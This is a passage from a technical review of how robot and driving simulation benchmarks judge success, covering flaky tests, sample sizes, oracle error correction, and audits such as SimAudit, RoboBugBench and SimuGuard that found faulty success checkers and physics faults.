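| Average: fail if the mean distance is below 1.5 m | Pass, at 2.26 m |
| Held: fail after two values in a row below 1.5 m | Fail after 6 s |
| Held: fail after four values in a row below 1.5 m | Pass |

Judging a run by its worst moment always gives the same verdict as judging it by the first time it crosses the threshold. The first crossing also gives a time, but if the test stops there, the log won't include any closer approach the drone would have made later. Requiring the violation to last for some time filters out sensor glitches, but it also lets a brief collision pass, and the tester has to choose the duration as well as the threshold. Smoothing a signal has a similar drawback. When Seligmann and colleagues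 smoothed the mismatch between a robot's successive plans more heavily, their alarms became more accurate but came later.

For a goal, the effects are reversed. LIBERO's checker uses the first crossing, and requiring the goal state to last would make it stricter. The audit tool SimAudit, for example, requires success to last one second. A checker can also require another condition to hold at the same moment. *SkillWeaver* (2026) requires the gripper to have released the object, because the SIMPLER benchmark's original rule also passes a robot that places the object but never lets go.

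The result also depends on how a tool calculates the worst moment. *HIFuzz* (2023), a tool for testing small drones, compares each flight with an ideal one. For every position in the ideal flight, it measures the distance to the nearest position in the actual flight, and it reports the largest of these distances. It doesn't also measure from the actual flight to the ideal one, so a drone that flew the whole ideal route but made a detour over a neighbouring field would have a deviation of about zero.

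### Tests that do not repeat

The same test can pass on one run and fail on the next, which software testers call flakiness. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran randomly generated driving tests ten times each and counted those with both passes and failures. They checked up to four requirements, such as staying in lane and keeping away from other cars, so most of the results are ranges:

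| Simulator and driving system | Tests | Tests with mixed verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 100 | 0–40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 22–74% |
| BeamNG, lane keeping only | 1,000 | 1% |

The 74% is doubtful. It represents 744 tests with mixed verdicts, but the study also gives 744 as the number of tests that failed at least once in ten runs. If both counts are right, no test failed all ten times. Yet when the researchers ran 1,000 random tests once each, 712 failed, which is more than expected if no test failed every time. The 744 may therefore include tests that failed in all ten runs.

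These percentages are also higher than the chance that a single rerun changes the verdict. A test that passes 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs.

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that 96 of 220 CARLA scenarios (43.6%) gave different results over ten runs, compared with 3 of 1,000 in a simpler simulator, MetaDrive. They counted a scenario as flaky if the number of violations changed, so they included scenarios where the car ran one red light in some runs and two in others, even though it would fail every time. In one of the least stable CARLA scenarios, another car sometimes accelerated past the tested car before cutting in, which caused a severe collision. In other runs it cut in from further back, and the tested car recovered.

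Almost all the CARLA scenarios began to differ within the first three observations, which suggests that the cause is how the simulator sets up a scene. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) lists other causes for a wheeled robot in the Gazebo simulator: rounding in the physics calculations, the timing of camera images, the varying speed of the neural network and delays in messages between programs. Its method is meant to shorten failing tests by removing parts that the failure does not need. If each shortened test ran only once, a lucky pass would make the removed part look essential, so the method repeats runs and compares the results statistically.

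Some researchers discard unstable tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) removed the 1–5% of its driving tests that were flaky. This makes the remaining verdicts more reliable but tends to remove borderline cases. Khatiri and colleagues observe that mixed verdicts are most common in borderline drone tests, which they consider the most interesting. In their driving study, Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one with impossible physics (the streets disappeared), so most of the others could contain real failures.

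*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running a test in several simulators and putting more trust in verdicts on which they agree. Disagreement is harder to interpret because it may come from differences in how the simulators model tyres or cameras.

The usual evaluations of robot arms reveal little about whether individual verdicts would repeat. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a success rate of 80.03% on the 10,030 variants of LIBERO-Plus, but ran each variant once and notes that this cannot measure whether the result would repeat. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) repeats the whole benchmark three times and reports how much the average varies. The average could stay almost constant while many individual verdicts change, as long as equal numbers change from pass to fail and from fail to pass.

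*SkillWeaver* repeats its evaluations because results for the same model vary, and then reports the best run, which inflates the score. If a robot succeeds half the time on 24 independent episodes, the best of three runs averages about 14 successes instead of 12.

### How many runs a claim needs

The number of runs depends on the claim. The figures below are for 95% confidence and assume independent runs:

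| Claim | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| The success rate is known to within 10 points (if near 50%) | About 100 |
| The success rate is known to within 5 points (if near 50%) | About 400 |
| The robot fails less than 5% of the time | 59 without a failure |
| The robot fails less than 1% of the time | 299 without a failure |

Rare faults make short tests unreliable. *HIFuzz* reports a drone bug that appeared in about one of every seven real take-offs and never in simulation. Three real take-offs would miss such a bug 63% of the time, and a tester would need 20 for a 95% chance of seeing it.

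Repeating one scenario also doesn't replace testing more scenarios. Ten runs in each of ten kitchens show how reliable the robot is in those kitchens, but they give less information about other kitchens than one run in each of 100. To check for flakiness before the main experiment, Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes about 25 hours if a run lasts five minutes.

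The tester must then combine the results of the repeated runs. Tuzikov's RoboBugBench accepts a repair only if it passes all three runs. If a correct repair passes each run with probability 0.9, the benchmark accepts it with probability $0.9^3 = 0.73$. A majority vote would accept it with probability 0.97, but would also accept half of the repairs that work only half the time. Requiring all three passes accepts one in eight of those.

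### Correcting a success rate

More runs reduce random variation, but they don't remove the bias of a fallible oracle. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $a$ the share of failures that the oracle passes and $b$ the share of successes that it fails. The reported rate is

$$r = p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a.$$

If half of the runs truly succeed, and the oracle passes 10% of failures and fails 2% of successes, then $r = 0.49 + 0.05 = 54\%$. The bias depends on how good the robot is. With the same oracle, a robot that succeeds 10% of the time gets 18.8%, almost double, while one that succeeds 95% of the time gets 93.6%. Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

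$$p = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b} = \frac{0.54 - 0.10}{0.88} = 50\%.$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction needs good estimates of $a$ and $b$, but audits are often small. If an audit finds that the oracle passed 2 of 20 failures, the true value of $a$ could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. The corrected success rate in the example would then be between 34% and 55%.

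The correction also fails when the oracle hardly distinguishes successes from failures, because the denominator, $1 - a - b$, is then close to zero. For RoboFAC-7B, the failure detector that rejected almost everything, the denominator would be 0.067, and the correction would multiply any error in the reported rate by 15.

The most serious problem is that $a$ depends on how a robot fails. Suppose two robots both succeed half the time. One fails by dropping the object far from the shelf, and the oracle passes only 2% of these failures. The other fails by leaving it on the edge of the shelf, and the oracle passes 30%. Their reported success rates are 50% and 64%. Correcting both with the average values from the example gives 45% and 61%, which makes the false difference slightly larger. To compare robots, a tester therefore has to measure the oracle's errors separately for each one, and again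 after training, since a robot can learn new ways to fail.

### RoboBugBench's audit

Tuzikov measured how often RoboBugBench's oracle gives a false pass and how often it gives a false fail. The benchmark contains 33 real bugs in Nav2, a navigation system for mobile robots. For each bug, the oracle typically checks five conditions that the buggy software violates and a correct repair should satisfy, and another five that the buggy software already satisfies and a repair must not break. The conditions concern quantities such as distance to the goal, collisions and speed.

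On repairs that the audit had labelled independently, the oracle made one false rejection in 6 cases and two false acceptances in 8. An earlier version had rejected 43.8% of correct repairs because of a defect in the grader. During the benchmark's development, a broken connection also made every episode record zeros for about a day. Two checks missed this because they read only the log, not the measurements.

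The harder test was the one with 11 counterfeit and 5 correct repairs, all of which the oracle accepted. Tuzikov then kept the recorded runs and changed only the rule for combining them. The original rule asks whether each run falls within a range based on the reference repair. The alternative uses a statistical test, the Mann–Whitney test, to ask whether the runs as a group look like the reference runs. For example, if the reference takes 40 to 50 seconds to reach the goal and a counterfeit takes 48 to 50 seconds every time, each run is within the range but the group is unusually slow. A larger significance level $\alpha$ makes the test stricter:

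| Rule | Counterfeits rejected (of 11) | Correct repairs rejected (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Each run within the range | 0 | 0 |
| Group comparison, $\alpha = 0.001$ | 1 | 0 |
| Group comparison, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 4 | 0 |
| Group comparison, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 7 | 1 |

Tuzikov therefore advises fixing the aggregation rule before the criteria. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the new rule caught four counterfeits without any new measurements or conditions. The remaining counterfeits need an oracle that records more of the software's internal state.

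The advice is sensible, but the evidence that the new rule doesn't reject correct repairs is weak. It accepted all 5 correct repairs, yet a sample that small is consistent with a false-rejection rate as high as 45%. The group comparison also tests whether a repair behaves like the reference, which is a stricter requirement than being correct. A repair that makes the robot keep a little further from walls could be correct and still fail. More runs would make this problem worse, because the test would detect smaller harmless differences.

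Under the original rule, the three language models that Tuzikov tested repaired 24.2%, 30.3% and 36.4% of the bugs. The paper advises reading these rates as bounds, because false acceptances raise them and the requirement to pass all three runs lowers them. But a rate with errors in both directions is neither an upper nor a lower bound. If the oracle accepted no wrong repairs but rejected 27% of the correct ones, as in the example with a pass probability of 0.9, the best model's true rate would be about 50%. If many of the accepted repairs only hid the symptom, the true rate could be far below 36.4%.

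The correction formula doesn't give a reliable estimate of the true repair rate. With the audit's rates of 2 in 8 and 1 in 6, it gives about 20% for the best model and an impossible −1% for the worst. The counterfeits can't provide a better value for $a$, because their author knew the bug and the oracle's conditions, and the models did not. The ranking of the models is also uncertain. Tuzikov calculates that reliably detecting a 12-point difference would take about 101 bugs, and a 6-point difference about 410. The accepted repairs are public, so someone could read them and count how many actually remove the bug.

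## What audits of success checkers have found

The usual evidence that a benchmark's success checker works is that it passes an expert, a script or person that completes the task properly. RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, repeats this test in every evaluation and uses a generated scene only if its scripted expert passes the checker there.

The test would catch a checker that fails the expert. It can't catch false passes, because a checker that passed every rollout would pass the expert too. It also can't catch a checker that wrongly fails methods the expert doesn't use. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a RoboTwin task in which the robot has to put a shoe on a mat. The expert places the shoe with the toe pointing left, and the checker requires that direction although the instruction doesn't mention it. A robot that put the shoe on the mat with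 the toe pointing right therefore failed. Learned policies often end up in states the expert never reaches, because they stop partway through or finish the task differently.

### How SimAudit tests a checker

Song and colleagues built SimAudit, which uses a language-model agent to find such states. It works in four stages. Their main example is a RoboTwin task where the robot has to place a computer mouse on a stand.

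In the first stage, the agent writes down what the instruction requires, without using the checker's code. It then writes down what the code accepts. Keeping the two descriptions separate makes the agent less likely to read the checker's conditions into the instruction. For the mouse, the checker requires a horizontal distance of at most 3 cm from the stand and an "open" command to both grippers. It doesn't test the mouse's height or whether the mouse touches the stand.

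The agent then proposes up to four states in which the checker and a person should disagree, and names the line of code responsible for each. In one state, the robot holds the mouse above the stand and never puts it down. In another, the mouse rests off-centre but within the tolerance.

In the third stage, the agent writes a short program to produce each state in the unmodified simulator, using the benchmark's own robot motions where possible. For the first proposal, the robot grasps the mouse, carries it over the stand, lifts it and receives the command to open its gripper. The checker returns a pass one physics step later, and the episode ends as a success with the mouse still held in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

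Finally, a separate vision-language model reviews images of the scene taken by several cameras. It receives the instruction and the verdict but not the code, so the checker's logic can't influence its judgement. It rejects images that contradict the agent's claim, as well as states that exist only because the program teleported an object into place. In this case it confirmed a false pass.

Song and colleagues found ten RoboTwin defects in which the checker reported success while the robot still held the object. When they let the ten programs continue with the gripper commanded open, the object ended up in the right place every time. The early verdict is harmless if the robot was about to let go, but it is a false success if the robot would never have done so. The recorded episode is the same in both cases.

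### The defects and their causes

SimAudit's agent proposed 568 states for 142 tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo, a benchmark that combines simulated and real tests. The checker gave the predicted verdict for 183 of these states. After visual review and removal of duplicates, 61 defects in 49 tasks remained, 40 of them false passes and 21 false failures.

The visual review removed about two thirds of the 183 candidates. On RoboTwin, it reduced 91 candidates to 31 distinct defects. It rejected 37 as physically unrealistic and 19 because either the images contradicted the claim or the checker's verdict was reasonable. An audit based only on code and verdicts would have reported about three times as many defects as the visual review confirmed.

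Song and colleagues assign each defect one main cause:

| Cause | Example | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | The instruction asks for a stack in the centre, but the checker accepts it elsewhere | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Unstated requirement | A figure 8 fails after a half turn, although it looks the same | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Proxy signal | The checker reads the command to the gripper, not the position of its fingers | 15 | 0 | 1 |
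| Loose geometry | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Transient success | Three stacked blocks pass while they are toppling | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **All false passes** | | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| **All false failures** | | 11 | 1 | 9 |

Most of the causes can produce only one kind of error. Omitting a condition or drawing a region too large leads to false passes, and adding a requirement leads to false failures. Proxy signals can cause either. For example, RoboTwin's checkers count a gripper as open only if its last command was above 0.8, on a scale where larger values mean wider. One robot put a cup on its coaster and moved away, but failed because its last gripper command was 0.7.

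The defects suggest that RoboCasa365's success rates are too high and RoboDojo's too low, so they don't show that simulated success rates are generally too high. Many of RoboCasa365's errors come from shared functions that test only contact and horizontal distance. For example, an upside-down mug under the spout of a coffee machine passes the check. A weak function affects every task that uses it.

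Wan and colleagues argue that rule-based checks are credible only if their criteria and state estimates represent the task accurately. Missing conditions and unstated requirements are errors in the criteria, while a gripper command is a poor estimate of the state. A developer can find an error in the criteria by comparing the code with the instruction, but finding a poor estimate also requires knowing how the simulator behaves.

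### Defects the audit may have missed

Two people independently examined the 61 defects and confirmed all of them. They also examined 50 of the candidates that the review had rejected and found no real defects. SimAudit's reports therefore appear precise, but these checks don't measure how many defects it missed.

The agent proposed an average of four states per task, which was also the maximum, so it must have reached the limit on every task. A higher limit might have revealed more defects. Song and colleagues don't report checking the 385 states in which the checker didn't give the predicted verdict. Some of the programs meant to create those states may have failed to produce one that would have exposed a real defect. The 93 tasks without a reported defect may still have faulty checkers.

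Neither SimAudit nor the audit by Chen and colleagues appears to be complete. Chen and colleagues list five RoboTwin tasks in which the checker requires more than the instruction states. SimAudit also counts five unstated requirements in RoboTwin, but two of them, for picking up two bottles and for moving a stapler, are not on Chen and colleagues' list, so the two audits share at most three tasks. SimAudit may have found the other tasks on Chen and colleagues' list and classified them under a different cause, since some involve releasing the gripper.

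A more direct test would be to plant known defects in checkers and count how many the audit finds. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) did this with the oracle of a software-agent benchmark, and eight checks detected 54 of 57 faulty variants.

### Repairing the checkers

Song and colleagues repaired each checker in three steps. They first replaced proxy signals with measurements of the physical state. For example, a repaired checker counts an object as released when the gripper's parts no longer exert force on it. They then added missing conditions from the instruction and removed any that weren't in it. Finally, they required the conditions to hold for one second, so a toppling stack no longer passes.

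The repaired checkers accepted 1,233 expert episodes and gave the correct verdict on the states that had exposed the defects. The expert episodes still cover only the expert's way of doing the task, and those states cover only known defects, so a repair that introduced a new error elsewhere could pass both tests.

Researchers can fix a mismatch between an instruction and its checker by changing either one. Chen and colleagues removed the shoe's direction from the checker, but for a task about arranging blocks by size, they added the missing order to the instruction. After changing a checker, researchers can rescore recorded rollouts, but after changing an instruction, they have to make the robot repeat the task.

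### Scoring the same rollouts again

Song and colleagues then scored rollouts of released policies with both versions of the checkers. Six of the results show the range:

| Policy | Benchmark | Success, original checker | Success, repaired checker | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | RoboTwin 2.0 | 93.9% | 90.8% | 3.3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | RoboTwin 2.0 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 5.6% |
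| GR00T N1.5, all training data | RoboCasa365 | 41.2% | 38.8% | 2.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, 30% of the data | RoboCasa365 | 37.7% | 33.8% | 5.4% |
| Rex-M1 | RoboDojo | 35.5% | 40.0% | 4.5% |
| VPP | RoboDojo | 30.0% | 39.1% | 9.1% |

The largest change, 9.1%, is about 10 of 110 episodes. On RoboDojo and RoboCasa365, the researchers tested only tasks with a known defect, so the share would probably be smaller across either full benchmark. The RoboTwin figures cover all 50 tasks.

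The average error can be small even when the error on a single task is very large. On "click bell", X-VLA's success rate fell from 95% to 20% and $\pi_{0.5}$ lost every success, because the gripper had stopped above the bell without touching it. LingBot-VA kept all its successes, although the published counts imply that it made only about five attempts. The original checker relied on the simulator's list of contacts, which included contacts between objects up to 2 cm apart. According to Zhou and colleagues, RoboTwin's physics engine generates contacts between any two shapes closer than that distance, which would explain the error.

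The number of defects with a given cause is a poor predictor of how much that cause affects scores. Proxy signals were the main cause of 15 of RoboTwin's 31 defects, but errors in detecting a grasp accounted for only 15 of the 205 changed verdicts across the five policies. The repaired checker keeps checking after the first success, so a robot that releases the object a moment later still passes and its verdict does not change. Transient success was the main cause of only one defect but accounted for 50 changed verdicts. Another 92 came from robots that were credited with pressing a bell, an alarm clock or a stapler without touching it.

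### Why the rankings did not change

The repairs didn't change the ranking of the policies on any of the three benchmarks. This is partly reassuring, since researchers use benchmarks mainly to compare policies. On RoboTwin, each of the five policies lost between 2.7 and 3.9 points, so the differences between their scores changed little.

But most policies' scores were too far apart for errors of this size to change their order. Almost 25 points separated the second and third policies on RoboTwin, for example. Where two policies were closer, the repair sometimes mattered much more. On RoboDojo, it cut Rex-M1's lead over VPP from six episodes to one. The stable rankings support comparisons between policies with very different scores, but not a claim that a new method is two points better than the last one.

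They are also weak evidence of what a robot can do. Anyone choosing between X-VLA and LingBot-VA to press buttons would have thought both policies were capable when only one was. The success-rate correction described earlier couldn't fix this with a single average error rate, because the false passes were concentrated in some policies.

### An audit that began with suspicious improvements

Chen and colleagues looked for faults in success checkers by studying methods that approximate or reuse parts of a vision-language-action model's calculation to make it faster. These shortcuts add no new ability, so it is suspicious when the faster model succeeds more often than the original. On tasks where this happened, they plotted the paths of the objects and the gripper against the region the checker accepts. They then looked for similar faults elsewhere in seven benchmarks.

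They found 22 bugs, and only some of them were in the checkers:

- Nine were mismatches between the instruction, the checker and the demonstrations, like the direction of the shoe.
- Six affected the start of the task. In LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO, a robot received the instruction to turn a stove on while the checker required it to be off. In a RoboCasa task, the robot had to move objects from one counter to another, but both could turn out to be the same counter, so the task was complete before the robot moved. After the repair, $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate on that task fell from 20% to 0%.
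- Seven made tests hard to repeat. In RoboTwin, two runs with the same random seed could receive different instructions.

Chen and colleagues also describe four design limitations, which make the benchmark a poor test even when it works as programmed. Some checkers ignore how an object reached its goal, and some results depend heavily on a fixed distance threshold. Many objects have unrealistic masses; one hammer weighs 1 g. The simulator smooths the robot's movements, which hides jerky commands.

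The following results compare the original model with an accelerated version, before and after each change:

| Task | Change | Original model | Accelerated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe on mat | Accept both directions | 65% → 74% | 68% → 69% |
| Bottles in bin | Require the gripper above the bin just before the bottle falls in | 24% → 24% | 28% → 22% |
| Fan on pad | Change the fan's mass from 10 to 600 g | 40% → 38% | 61% → 33% |
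| LIBERO-PRO Spatial-Task | Give the robot the correct instruction | 0.4% → 53.2% | 0.6% → 52.2% |

In all four rows, the original model moves from behind to ahead. SimAudit found stable rankings, but it compared separate policies. An accelerated model is a close variant of the original, so a few verdicts can change which one ranks higher.

Several of the reversals are also weak evidence about which version is better. On LIBERO-PRO, both versions rose from almost complete failure to about 53%, which matters much more than the one-point difference between them. The choice of tasks may also exaggerate the shifts. Chen and colleagues started with tasks on which an accelerated version had done unexpectedly well, and part of such a lead is often luck, so new rollouts would tend to reduce it even without a repair. Repairs that only rescore recorded rollouts avoid this problem, but those that changed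 the mass or the instruction needed new rollouts.

The fan's mass had the largest effect on the comparison, although the checker's rule stayed the same. A grip near the edge can hold a 10 g fan but not a 600 g one. The verdict on the light fan was correct for the simulated scene but misleading about a real fan. Part of the later drop in success may reflect unfamiliarity with the heavier fan, since the original model's success rate rose from 38% to 53% after training with it.

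One of their remedies replaces the success rate with a score that gives each successful rollout between 0.4 and 1 point, depending on how smooth the model's commands were compared with the other three versions. On a scanning task, one accelerated model succeeded 36% of the time but scored 14.4, the minimum of 0.4 points per success. The original model succeeded 31% of the time and scored 31 because its commands were the smoothest. The score shows that the accelerated model moved less smoothly, which could matter on a real robot, but it doesn't show that any of its successes were false.

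### When the physics engine is at fault

A correctly coded checker can also give a misleading verdict if the simulator moves an object for no physical reason. Zhou and colleagues use their tool SimuGuard to find such cases, including the earlier example of the can that shot out of its basket. The checker correctly detected that the can was not in the basket, but the physics engine had caused the failure.

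SimuGuard can also replay an episode exactly, which allowed Zhou and colleagues to trace the cause. The engine, PhysX, uses small triangles to find the distance between two objects. The version in RoboTwin wrongly treats some triangles as too small to use, and can then report a deep overlap between objects that don't touch. For the can and the basket, the median reported overlap was 21.5 mm. The engine tries to remove the overlap within one 4 ms step, which requires a speed of about 5.4 m/s. Lowering the size limit for triangles removed all 20 false contacts the researchers had traced and kept the four real contacts they tested.

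The fault also affected RoboTwin's expert. On the basket task, the benchmark had skipped 22 scenes because the expert failed there, and 16 of those failures involved such an ejection. When Zhou and colleagues limited the speed at which the engine separates objects, 13 of those 16 scenes passed. Testing every scene with an expert therefore didn't protect the benchmark from the fault and removed some good scenes from the evaluation.

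Old scores are harder to correct for a physics fault than for a checker error, because nobody knows what the robot would have done next if the fault had not occurred. LingBot-VA's reported success rate on five container tasks was 83.1%. Excluding the episodes affected by the fault raises it to 98.0%, while replaying them with a temporary speed limit gives 87.3%. The replays also turned 10 of 19 affected successes into failures. Repairing the physics engine and rerunning the policy avoids choosing between these estimates.

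Zhou and colleagues compared five models in simulation and on a real robot. The rank correlation between simulated and real results was 0.40 with the original engine and 0.97 with the repaired one. This suggests that physics faults can change rankings, but the evidence is weak because each model made only 30 attempts on the real robot and some of the simulated scores were close together. For example, in the repaired engine, HyVLA succeeded in 94 of 100 rollouts and LingBot-VA in 98, but HyVLA then matched LingBot-VA's 98% by succeeding in 196 of 200 further rollouts.

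### Correct verdicts on poor tasks

A benchmark can have a perfect checker and realistic physics and still be a poor test of ability. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, built a small model to see which benchmarks a robot can master without the skills they are supposed to require. The model has about 90 million parameters and can't process text, so it receives a code for the task instead of the instruction. This works because each benchmark uses a fixed set of instructions.

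| Benchmark | Small model | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, spatial tasks | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO, long tasks | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, standard scenes | 60.4% | 95.8% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |

The small model's scores are slightly inflated because Jiang and colleagues report the best of several saved versions, chosen on the test tasks themselves. Even so, a policy can score highly on LIBERO without understanding language, so a high score doesn't show that a policy understands it. The robot did put the objects where the instruction said, and a person watching would also have passed it. Repairing the checker therefore wouldn't help, and the benchmark needs different tasks, for example with new instructions or more varied scenes.

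Jiang and colleagues found a related problem in CALVIN, in which a robot carries out chains of five tasks. In training, the blocks can start anywhere within a range, but the standard test always uses the same starting positions. When they drew new positions from the training range, X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks to 3.14. The original verdicts may all have been correct, but they covered only one arrangement of the blocks.

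Jiang and colleagues examined claims of a new best result on LIBERO and could prove from the published averages that the improvement was statistically significant for only 19.8% of them. Many of the others may be real improvements, but an average doesn't contain enough information to tell. Jiang and colleagues therefore want benchmarks with fixed test sets to require developers to report the outcome of every episode. If developers also stored the simulator states, other researchers could rescore the same episodes whenever someone repaired a checker.
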